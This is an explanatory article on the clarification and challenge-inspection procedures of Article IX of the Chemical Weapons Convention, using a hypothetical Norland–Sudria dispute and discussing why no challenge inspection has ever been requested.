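# Clarification and consultation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its use as a model for AI compute agreements

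## What is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and who decides whether a state has broken it?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty under which almost every state has given up chemical weapons. Under Article IX, a government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for an explanation, which the other must give within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the treaty's governing bodies or to a short-notice inspection. Later sections apply the same procedure to AI compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run AI models.

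An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, judges that states' reservations reduced the ban to little more than a promise not to use gas first. (Trapp, a chemist, advised the Convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years in senior posts at the organisation that carries it out.) Talks on a full ban began in Geneva in 1980. An estimated 25 states were developing chemical weapons by the 1980s, according to van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and the Kurdish town of Halabja created much of the pressure for a ban. States began signing the Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

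A state bound by the Convention, called a State Party, may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any it has. The Convention had 193 States Parties in November 2025. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had never signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified it.

Each State Party must also submit declarations, which are official reports of what it holds and does. The first, required by Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention, is due within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state and covers any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Further annual declarations cover the parts of the civilian chemical industry that could contribute to a weapons programme. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Convention, then visit the declared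 sites to check the reports. By the end of August 2025 they had made 3,518 inspections connected with weapons and 4,891 in industry, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. By then, the states with chemical weapons had destroyed all 72,304 tons they had declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

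### The ban is wider than the inspections

Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making such a chemical) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine in a tank at a waterworks is legal, for example, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a cylinder to drop on a town. Because the definition does not depend on a list, it also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet invented.

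Inspectors could hardly work from a rule like that, since they would have to check the intentions behind every toxic chemical in every factory. Routine inspection therefore follows three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses, in modest commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. States must also declare some other chemical plants that produce above certain thresholds. Trapp points out that this is still closer to risk assessment and spot checks than to the strict bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors apply to uranium and plutonium.

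Routine inspections would not find everything the treaty forbids. For example, police may use riot control agents such as CS tear gas, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. A state must declare which of these agents it holds but need not accept regular inspections of them. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, conceded in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that the staff therefore cannot verify that states use them only for policing. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, also lag behind the chemistry. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal, but states began the first amendment of the schedules only after attackers used one in the 2018 poisoning in the English city of Salisbury.

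The OPCW's staff cannot investigate these gaps on their own initiative. The organisation "has no authority to seize itself of any matter", as the Director-General put it in the same speech, so no formal process begins unless a government raises a doubt about something outside the inspected sites.

### Three bodies, two ways of counting votes

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the OPCW into three bodies. The most senior is the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and in which every State Party has a seat and one vote. The Conference decides procedural questions by simple majority and should decide substantive ones by consensus if it can. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" is enough.

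Those last words matter because states that abstain are not counted. In June 2018 a special session voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff work out who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By Trapp's figures, 152 states attended. The 82 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of the 106 cast, but they came from only a little over half of the states attending. If the rule had counted all member states, the proposal would have needed 129 votes.

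The Executive Council handles compliance concerns between the annual conferences. It has 41 members, elected by the Conference for two-year terms: nine from Africa, nine from Asia, five from Eastern Europe, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, ten from a group of Western European and other states, and one from Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean in turn. Sixteen of the seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. No member has a veto. A decision of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Fourteen governments can therefore block a decision without any of them openly opposing it. Procedural questions need 21 votes. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they must treat it as one of substance unless 28 of them decide otherwise.

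Article VIII does not require the Council to seek consensus first. Legal commentators whom Trapp cites explain the omission by urgency: possible violations need quick decisions, and waiting for consensus would let a few members block them. Even so, for about its first 15 years the Council decided nearly everything by consensus, and when it could not reach consensus, it delayed or did nothing. Voting has since become more common. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Daxue, who led China's delegation to the 2025 Conference, complained there that states now call for a vote by default.

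The third body is the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff, which includes the inspectors. The Director-General leads it for a four-year term, renewable once. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. They must carry out inspections in the least intrusive way that will do the job, and ask only for the information they need. If their verification work raises a doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, Article VIII obliges them to tell the Council. This duty covers only doubts that arise during verification, and does not authorise the staff to investigate a newspaper report or another government's accusation.

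A state party can also ask the Secretariat for technical help under Article VIII, including help evaluating chemicals, and OPCW experts make technical assistance visits on that basis. Ukraine asked for several visits after finding suspicious grenades along the front line. Ukrainian investigators collected samples of the grenades and soil, the visiting experts checked that the chain of custody was intact, and two laboratories independently tested the samples for toxic chemicals. The Secretariat issued three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, and in each case both laboratories had found CS. The OPCW's Director-General explained that Ukraine had asked for help in identifying chemicals, and that establishing the facts of an alleged attack or identifying the attacker would have required a different kind of investigation with a different legal basis.

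### Finding facts and judging them

The Ukrainian samples also show the limits of technical work. A laboratory can establish that a grenade contained CS, but police may lawfully use CS, so whether someone broke the Convention depends on who used the grenade and for what purpose. Trapp describes fact-finding as translation, in which the Secretariat's inspectors turn a legal question (did this state comply?) into technical ones that measurement can answer, and the Council and Conference then have to turn the answers back into a legal conclusion. For that to work, the technical finding has to bear directly on the legal question, and everybody must already accept the methods and criteria.

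No article of the Convention names the body that decides whether a state has broken it, and the negotiators disagreed about who should decide. Some insisted that each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, trace the vagueness to the United States, which for almost the whole negotiation demanded a clause ruling out any collective decision on whether a party was complying. It dropped the demand in the final days, too late to redraft the surrounding articles.

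Dorn and Scott nevertheless think the treaty implies the power. The Council may ask a state to put a situation right, which it would hardly do without first deciding that something was wrong. The Conference may suspend a state's rights "until" the state does what its obligations require, so somebody has to decide when the state is in breach and when it no longer is. Their practical argument may be stronger. If enough members want to declare a violation they will, and only an express prohibition could have stopped them. Trapp reaches the same conclusion from the voting rules, arguing that a body meant to decide by majority must be meant to decide. This seems weaker, since a voting rule does not settle which questions a body may vote on. But Trapp also notes one case where the treaty is explicit. After a challenge inspection (the short-notice kind that one state can demand in another), it tells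 the Council to consider whether any non-compliance has occurred.

Dorn and Scott's first argument proves slightly less than it appears to, because Article VIII lets the Council act on "doubts or concerns" as well as on established violations. The Council can therefore ask a state to change something without ruling that the state broke the treaty. States have found this useful. By 2011 it was clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, a failure to meet one of the treaty's central obligations. After more than a year of negotiation, States Parties adopted a decision that allowed destruction to continue under extra reporting and regular review. Trapp observes that the word "compliance" appears only twice in the decision, both times in the preamble.

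Governments can still reach their own verdicts. In 2018 France launched a partnership of states that share evidence on chemical attacks and publish the names of people and organisations under sanctions for them, and 41 states had joined by August 2019. The OPCW's Secretariat has also moved beyond establishing facts and into judgement. Since the vote of June 2018 it has named perpetrators in Syria, which several states regard as amending the treaty without following the formal amendment process. The Council and the Conference still decide how to respond to its findings.

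### What can follow

Under paragraph 36 of Article VIII, the Council must consult the states involved, and it may then request the state in question to "redress the situation within a specified time". If the Council thinks more is necessary, it can inform all States Parties, take the matter to the Conference, or recommend measures for the Conference to adopt. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, it must bring the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The paragraph also covers abuse of the treaty's rights, so a state that makes accusations in bad faith could in principle face the same process.

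Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference imposes the heavier measures. If a state fails to do what the Council requested in the time allowed, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend that state's rights and privileges until it complies. It cannot expel the state, because Article VIII guarantees membership. Dorn and Scott expected that the state would most likely lose its right to vote and its access to the trade in chemicals. They had to guess, because the negotiators had tried to draw up a list of sanctions but gave up when some states preferred to leave the choice to the Conference. The Conference went more than two decades without using this power, until it suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021.

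If a forbidden activity threatens serious damage to the purpose of the treaty, the Conference may also recommend "collective measures" to its members. Each government decides for itself whether to follow the recommendation, for example by imposing a trade embargo. Dorn and Scott reported that international lawyers disagreed about whether such a recommendation could include military action. Trapp treats the use of force as a matter for the Security Council alone.

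The last step in Article XII, as in paragraph 36, is referral to the United Nations. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the issue and its conclusions to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, which no OPCW body can. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution there to protect themselves or an ally, even after two-thirds of the OPCW's Executive Council has voted to send the case.

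## What steps does Article IX set out, and how long may each take?

The first seven paragraphs of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* set out how a government with doubts about another's conduct can seek an explanation, before the Executive Council or the Conference acts against that state. The first government can ask the other directly, ask through the Executive Council, or take the matter to all the States Parties. The remaining 18 paragraphs govern challenge inspections.

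Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the article as a safety net for doubts that routine inspections cannot settle. According to Bernauer, the negotiators almost copied the general duties and the bilateral step from a draft treaty that the United States proposed in 1984, and the procedure for going through the Council also closely resembled that draft.

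Suppose that one state, Norland, has satellite images of a new building at a pesticide factory in another state, Sudria, and trade records showing that the factory has begun buying large amounts of phosphorus compounds. Sudria's latest annual declaration lists no new plant there. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, states must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of an unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because weapons makers use these elements most. Norland cannot tell from the images whether the new plant makes less than that and needs no declaration, makes more but an official left it off the form, or makes a nerve agent.

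### Asking the other government directly

Paragraph 1 requires states to consult and cooperate on any matter concerning the treaty's purpose or how they carry it out. They can do this directly, through the OPCW, or through other international procedures, including those of the United Nations. The paragraph sets no deadline, and a state can use it even if it doesn't doubt another state's compliance.

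Under paragraph 2, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve doubts about compliance by exchanging information and consulting each other. The drafters wrote "shall" where they wanted a firm duty, so "should" is better read as strong encouragement, and "whenever possible" softens it further. The same sentence also preserves every state's right to request a challenge inspection. The U.S. government therefore concludes that a state need not exhaust bilateral talks before it asks for inspectors. *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2018 article in The Trench by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, agrees that states can use consultation and inspection separately, in succession or in parallel, although the treaty encourages them to keep inspection as a last resort. Norland could therefore request an inspection on the first day without sending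 any letters.

If Norland sends a request, Sudria must reply as soon as possible, and no later than 10 days after the request. The reply must contain information "sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how that information resolves the matter. A bare denial does not meet this requirement, and neither do production records without an explanation of what they prove. After the Salisbury poisoning, a dispute arose over whether the answering state is entitled to take the full 10 days.

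Making a request is much easier than answering one. Norland only has to believe that something raises a doubt about compliance, and it does not have to enclose its evidence. It can ask without alleging a possible violation, because the paragraph also covers a "related matter" that is merely ambiguous. The text does not prescribe a form for the request, but states usually send a note verbale, a formal unsigned diplomatic note.

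Ten days can be tight for a government that has to get the facts from a private company. The *CWC Clarification Procedures* of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give a company five working days to supply the information the government needs. With a weekend in between, that leaves officials about three of the ten days to check the company's figures, agree on a text and send it. BIS also undertakes to contact the company as early as practicable before the formal request, which should gain a little time.

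In the example, Norland sends its request on 1 March and Sudria must reply by 11 March. Sudria replies on the last day that the line makes 25 tonnes a year of a pesticide ingredient, below the 30-tonne threshold, and encloses a one-page summary of output. Norland is not persuaded, because the factory seems to have bought enough phosphorus compounds to make several times that amount. Zanders notes in The Trench that states expect a reply to add to what declarations and routine inspections have already shown, but that the treaty does not require this.

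The two governments could still settle the matter between themselves. Paragraph 2 lets any two or more states arrange inspections or other procedures by mutual consent, so Sudria might invite Norland's chemists to walk through the building and look at the order books, but it may also decline a visit. If a visit leaves Norland dissatisfied, it keeps all its other rights under the treaty.

### Asking through the Executive Council

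A state can ask the Council for three kinds of help. Under paragraph 3, it can ask for information the Council already has. Under paragraph 4, it can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state. Under paragraph 5, it can ask for help in clearing up doubts about its own conduct. It does not have to write to the other government first.

Under paragraph 3, Norland could ask what the OPCW already knows about the pesticide factory, for instance from earlier inspections. The Council must provide "appropriate information in its possession", but it has no deadline. Norland might learn very little, because the word "appropriate" gives the Council a good deal of discretion. According to the U.S. government, the treaty's annex on confidentiality also limits what the Council can release, and a commercial plant's records may well contain trade secrets.

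Paragraph 4 has a proper timetable. Suppose that Norland goes to the Council on 12 March, the day after Sudria's disappointing reply.

| Step under paragraph 4 | Time allowed | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The Council forwards the request to Sudria through the Director-General | 24 hours after the Council receives it | 13 March |
| Sudria sends its clarification to the Council | As soon as possible, and within 10 days of receiving the request | 23 March |
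| The Council takes note of the clarification and forwards it to Norland | 24 hours after the Council receives it | 24 March |
| Whole exchange | 12 days at most | 24 March |

The negotiators had earlier planned a faster exchange. The August 1989 draft that Bernauer describes gave the questioned state 7 days to answer the Council, and the whole exchange would have taken 9 days. Bernauer mentions no deadline for the bilateral step. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), the complete text of August 1992, allowed 10 days for both routes and contained the final wording of Article IX.

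During these 12 days the Council does little more than pass messages between the two states. It must forward the request, and it could hardly debate it first, because the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) normally require at least 72 hours' notice of a meeting. Trapp calls the Council an interlocutor and mediator under this paragraph, which seems to overstate its role in the opening exchange. The limited role matches what many negotiators wanted. According to Bernauer, most Western and socialist countries saw compliance as mainly a matter between the two states concerned. When one state challenged another, they expected the organisation's staff to carry out the request and relay messages.

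If Norland finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask Sudria for further clarification. The 10-day limit applies only to the original request, and the paragraph sets no deadlines from this step on. Norland may be able to get around this by submitting a new request with a more precise question, which would start another 12-day exchange, since nothing in the text forbids this.

To help obtain the further clarification, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts from the Technical Secretariat, or from elsewhere if the Secretariat has no suitable staff. The experts examine all the available information and give the Council a factual report, which the U.S. government takes to mean one that makes no judgement. For example, they might calculate how much product Sudria's purchases of phosphorus compounds could yield, but they would leave the Council to decide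 whether Sudria had broken its obligations. Zanders points out in The Trench that the experts can draw on old inspection reports but cannot launch an inspection of their own. They would therefore have no way to reach evidence inside the building.

Norland has no right to an expert group. The text uses the word "may", so the Council decides, and it would probably need the usual 28 votes to approve one.

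If Norland is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. Norland and Sudria may both take part even if neither is a member. The treaty refers to clarification obtained through the further request and the expert group, which leaves it unclear whether Norland must have used both, since the Council may never have appointed a group. Zanders assumes that either is enough. The ambiguity matters less because the OPCW rules require the Council to meet "without delay" on concerns about compliance, and also whenever any member of the organisation wants help in clarifying another's conduct. The state that wants the item on the agenda must supply an explanatory memorandum. In practice, Norland could get a meeting within days, although the treaty sets no deadline.

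The Council may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate to resolve the situation. Article IX does not list these measures, but Zanders presumes in The Trench that they would include obtaining more information or persuading the state to put things right. Suppose that the experts report on 4 May that Sudria has bought enough phosphorus compounds for about 80 tonnes of product, and that they cannot trace the surplus from documents alone. Four days later, 25 members vote to recommend that Sudria open its stock records to the Secretariat, three votes short of the number needed to pass the proposal. Under the OPCW rules, members must then wait four months before reopening the rejected proposal, unless two-thirds of them agree to do so sooner.

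Paragraph 5 gives the state under suspicion a corresponding right. Sudria could itself ask the Council to help clarify the situation, and the Council would have to provide "such assistance as appropriate", again without a deadline. An innocent government might want this because a bilateral reply goes only to a rival that may have already made up its mind, whereas the Council can put the facts in front of everyone.

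Under paragraph 6, the Council must inform all States Parties about any request for clarification. This is probably the main reason to go through the Council, because Sudria will find it harder to send an evasive answer when more than 190 governments know that Norland has asked. Read broadly, paragraph 6 also covers bilateral requests, but these can stay private because neither government has a duty to tell the Council about them.

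### Taking the doubt to the Conference

If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting state may seek a special session of the Conference of the States Parties under paragraph 7. The 60 days start when the state submits its request to the Council, so writing only to the other state does not start them. For Norland, they end on 11 May. The U.S. government observes that an expert report has no deadline of its own but would have to arrive within this period to be useful.

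Norland itself decides whether its doubts are urgent, and if it decides they are, it does not have to wait the 60 days. The wait is therefore a weak barrier. It is weaker still because Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention already entitles any member to a special session, at any time and on any subject, if one third of the members support the request. Paragraph 7 refers to that rule and keeps the same threshold, which is 65 of the 193 States Parties.

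The treaty lets a state call a session of the full membership only if a third of the members back it. This requirement matters more than the time limits, because a state with good evidence but few allies may never get its case before the full membership. In 1989 the negotiators were still considering two less demanding options, which were to let any single state call a session or to require the backing of five to ten others. Bernauer reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both appeared to favour letting any single state do it.

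The session must open within 30 days after the Director-General receives a valid request, unless the request specifies otherwise. If Norland finds its 65 supporters by 12 May, the Conference will meet by 11 June, 102 days after the first letter. The Conference, like the Council, may then recommend any measure it deems appropriate. Paragraphs 1 to 7 oblige Sudria to provide clarification, but no step in them produces any other order that it must obey.

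### What the text leaves open

Article IX sets no test for whether an answer is sufficient. The bilateral paragraph uses the word "sufficient", but the Council procedure only requires the state to provide "the clarification", and the state that asked decides whether it is adequate. Sudria may sincerely maintain that a page of output figures answers a question about output, while Norland just as sincerely maintains that only purchase and stock records would do. This vagueness can be defended, because the same procedure has to deal with both a missing form and a suspected weapons programme, and no single standard of proof would suit both. Also, if Norland had to convince a majority that an answer was poor before it could ask again, states friendly to Sudria could end the inquiry after one letter. The drawback is that the whole procedure can finish without any neutral body ruling on whether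 Sudria answered the question.

A state that does not answer breaches Article IX, but the article sets no penalty for silence and does not treat it as evidence of guilt. Norland would have to turn to the treaty's general enforcement powers and persuade the Council to set Sudria a new deadline, backed by the threat of eventually suspending some of its rights. Trapp notes that the Convention does not rank violations by severity or distinguish technical failings from material ones. Governments must therefore decide for themselves how seriously to take an unanswered letter, and some will think suspension far too harsh a response.

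The text also lacks a filter for frivolous requests. Under paragraph 9, states must refrain from unfounded requests for inspections, and paragraph 17 allows three-quarters of the Council to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive. Neither rule applies to requests for clarification. The Council must forward these requests whatever it thinks of them, and the article does not limit how many a state may send. Sudria could respond to Norland's letter by demanding that Norland explain some activity of its own, and Norland would then have ten days to reply. Under Article VIII, the Council can consider abuse of the treaty's rights, but only with the usual majority and probably after the target has answered. The drafters seem to have accepted this risk because a letter is much less intrusive than an inspection. The proposals against abuse that Bernauer records, such as a screening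 panel, quotas and compensation for victims, all concerned inspections.

Finally, Sudria has no duty to stop the disputed activity while the questions continue. At the rate it admits to, the line would make about 7 tonnes of product between Norland's first letter and the opening of the Conference. Sudria could also use the time to remove the equipment and wash the floors. The negotiators had foreseen this problem for challenge inspections. Documents from 1989 required the host state to make sure that nobody cleaned up evidence after it learned of an inspection, and they allowed inspectors to patrol the perimeter and check vehicles leaving the site. Paragraphs 1 to 7 contain nothing similar, so a request for clarification is also a warning. Norland therefore has a good reason not to write first if it suspects a nerve agent plant, though the warning hardly matters if it thinks the most likely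 explanation is a missing form.

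## What is a challenge inspection, and why has none ever taken place?

Paragraph 8 of Article IX lets any State Party demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors are sent at short notice to a site on another State Party's territory or anywhere else under that state's control. The site can be civilian or military, declared or undeclared, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. A government can demand an inspection without first asking for clarification, which it might do if it thinks a written question would only give a violator time to clean up.

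The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no government had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. This was still true in February 2026, according to *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

### From the request to the gate

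Suppose Norland now suspects that Sudria is making a nerve agent in its new building. Norland sends an inspection request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport), and the observer Norland wants to send, and it must describe the size and type of the site. It must also say which provisions Sudria may be breaking and how, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. Norland does not have to prove its suspicion, and it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. These rules come from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

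The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and immediately check that it is complete. If something is missing, the Director-General helps Norland supply it. Preparations then begin.

Sudria might object that Norland should have asked for clarification first. China, Iran and Russia have taken this view, according to a law student's study, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The European Union has replied that the negotiators deliberately changed "shall" to "should" in the sentence on consulting first. In any case, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow the Council's deliberations to delay the inspectors.

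The Council can only stop the inspection altogether, and it has 12 hours to do so. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Norland and Sudria may not take part in the decision. The threshold does not fall when they drop out, so their absence has the same effect as two votes for going ahead, as Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out. (Tucker's report records a workshop that the Monterey Institute, an American graduate school, held for 28 experts from eight countries.)

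Under this rule, every abstention helps Norland, whereas abstentions in the Council's usual votes protect the accused state. An ambassador who cannot get instructions from home in time also helps Norland. Eleven members can prevent the Council from blocking a request by not voting, or nine others if Norland and Sudria both hold seats.

The Director-General must send Sudria the request, including the location, at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The team consists of specially designated OPCW inspectors, none from either country. If Norland submits its request at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the team lands 24 hours later, the time limits are as follows.

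| Step | Time allowed | Latest time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The Council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Sudria learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Sudria accepts Norland's perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team lands | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| Sudria brings the team to the site | 36 hours after the team lands | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
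| The two sides settle the perimeter | 72 hours after the team reaches the site | Saturday, 8 p.m. |
| Sudria lets the team in | 108 hours after the team lands | Saturday, 8 p.m. |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless Sudria agrees to more | The next Wednesday, 8 a.m. |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the inspectors may examine. The line Norland proposes must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Sudria can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of Norland's area, so in practice it will be larger. Tucker explains that a host might want a larger area because it keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside and creates more places to hide things. If the talks fail, Sudria's line becomes the final one, though Sudria must still give access to everything inside Norland's.

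The timetable is much tighter for many declared sites. At a declared industrial plant that handles scheduled chemicals, for example, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing and discussion before entry may take no more than three hours. A pesticide factory that makes only unscheduled chemicals does not count as declared for this purpose, even if its owner's government has declared it.

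Sudria could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. The annex has rules meant to stop evidence from leaving in the meantime. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, Sudria must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors arrive, they watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered the host's own records "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors may never search people or private cars, so a manager could take the production log home in his own car.

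### Managed access, the observer and the report

Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access, which means negotiated limits on what they see that protect secrets but still let them establish the facts. Sudria must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit, and it may protect its national security. It can clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room, but it may not do so to conceal a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look in from the doorway.

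British officials ran trial inspections at their own government's sites and concluded that some form of access is possible at any building, however sensitive. But managed access limits what inspectors can learn. In the Monterey workshop's fictional case, the host let them into 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room had held the forbidden work, they would have had a one in three chance of finding it. Some of the experts thought that random selection suited rows of similar storage bunkers but had been a mistake in a laboratory.

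Chemical analysis has limits too. The host can restrict it to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals, and then the inspectors' portable equipment would not show a new, unlisted nerve agent. The inspectors would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory to identify it. The Secretariat told the workshop that a team could realistically collect and analyse no more than about seven samples on site. At Sudria's factory, purchase orders and stock books might be more useful, since the doubt began with phosphorus compounds that nobody could account for.

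Norland may send an observer, whom Sudria should normally accept. If Sudria refuses, the final report must record the refusal. The observer sees only what Sudria allows but can make recommendations to the inspection team. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings. During one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

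The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. Sudria receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report, which goes to all States Parties, sets out the facts and assesses how much access and cooperation Sudria gave. The Council then considers whether Sudria has broken the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether Norland abused its right to request an inspection. Both states may take part in this review. If the Council finds a breach, it can recommend measures to the Conference. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether Norland should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

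### Washington's accusations against Iran

Iran ratified the Convention in 1997. From then until 2003, US intelligence agencies accused it of keeping a stockpile of chemical weapons, according to *Iran Chemical Overview*, a country profile by the American non-profit NTI. In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Iran denied breaking the treaty. A secret stockpile of that size would have been an extremely serious violation, but the United States never requested a challenge inspection.

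The United States did talk about requesting a challenge inspection. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that such inspections were an indispensable tool. Brugger's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reports that when asked the following month why his government had not requested one, Bolton blamed the OPCW's management and thought it would be risky to put such a burden on so troubled an organisation. He added that the United States had made effective use of private consultations, including several visits at other states' invitation. Another official said that Washington had identified "some candidates" for inspection, and Brugger judged that Iran was probably one.

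Bad management at the OPCW does little to explain why no challenge inspection has taken place. The OPCW had chosen a new head by the end of July 2002, and still no state requested one. NTI notes that American assessments largely changed after 2003, which may have removed the reason for a request for a while. But in 2018 the American ambassador, Kenneth Ward, told the OPCW that Iran had failed to declare a chemical weapons programme, according to remarks published by the United States Institute of Peace. The United States, Israel and several allies still believe that Iran has long had an illicit programme, according to *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from FDD, a Washington advocacy group.

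The Monterey experts met in May 2002, while the US government was still considering a request, and agreed that the first challenge inspection was long overdue. They argued that using the procedure would warn other governments and restore its deterrent effect, and that without use it might lose all credibility. They wanted one or two inspections a year, so that being inspected would become less of a scandal. They also pointed out that a government needs only a concern to request an inspection under the treaty, and that this can fall far short of proof.

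The experts also saw drawbacks. The OPCW had no budget for challenge inspections, so one would take money from routine work, although the experts did not think this should decide the matter. Many countries would take a demand made without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but such talks might alert a violator. A badly run first inspection could weaken the treaty. A request over something trivial would be counterproductive, and one with no real foundation could do as much harm as never using the procedure.

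The experts concluded that it would be hard to find a case that was serious but carried little political risk. That may be almost impossible, because a serious case means publicly accusing another government of making chemical weapons. Iran was a serious case if the American claims were right, and the United States had already taken on much of the political risk by making them in public, so something else must have kept it from requesting an inspection.

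### Why governments do not ask

States' fear that an inspection would find nothing is the explanation that best fits the record. The Monterey experts thought a state with filled munitions in a building would almost certainly refuse to open it, because refusal would do it less harm than being caught. The most they expected inspectors to find was a "whiff of cordite", meaning a pattern of discrepancies. A violator could then present an inconclusive report as proof of innocence. Greengarden replies that a state may request as many inspections as it likes. This is true, but a government whose first inspection had not proved a violation would find a second much harder to justify.

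The inspections at Barzah, a Syrian research centre near Damascus, give some idea of the problem. OPCW inspectors went there twice in 2017, under a special decision of the Council rather than as a challenge inspection, and found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and no forbidden activity. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France still bombed the centre, which they said was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, and critics of the strike could cite the clean results. Those results may have been weak evidence, since Syria had 38 days' notice of the first visit and the inspectors did not see every area.

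Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, made a more specific version of the argument in February 2026. Five European governments had just announced that the toxin epibatidine killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison. Blum told Meduza that somebody had probably made it in an ordinary chemical laboratory and could easily remove any traces before inspectors arrived. Epibatidine is also not on the treaty's schedules, so a host could restrict the analysis so that it missed the toxin.

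Greengarden argues that traces of chemical weapons are hard to erase, because chlorine, for example, reacts with wood, concrete and soil and leaves products that last for years. Both arguments can be right, since chlorine that soaks into a bombed building leaves far more behind than a small batch of poison made on a clean laboratory bench. A challenge inspection is therefore much better suited to a weapons factory or a large store than to an assassin's laboratory, but several of the best-known recent cases have been poisonings of individuals.

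Governments may also avoid requesting an inspection to protect their intelligence. The information in a request goes to the whole Council, and the Monterey experts expected it to leak from there. Greengarden reports that the workshop's organiser suspected this concern had kept the United States from requesting an inspection in Iran. The risk is manageable, since the requesting state need not reveal its sources and its observer can pass details to the inspectors in confidence.

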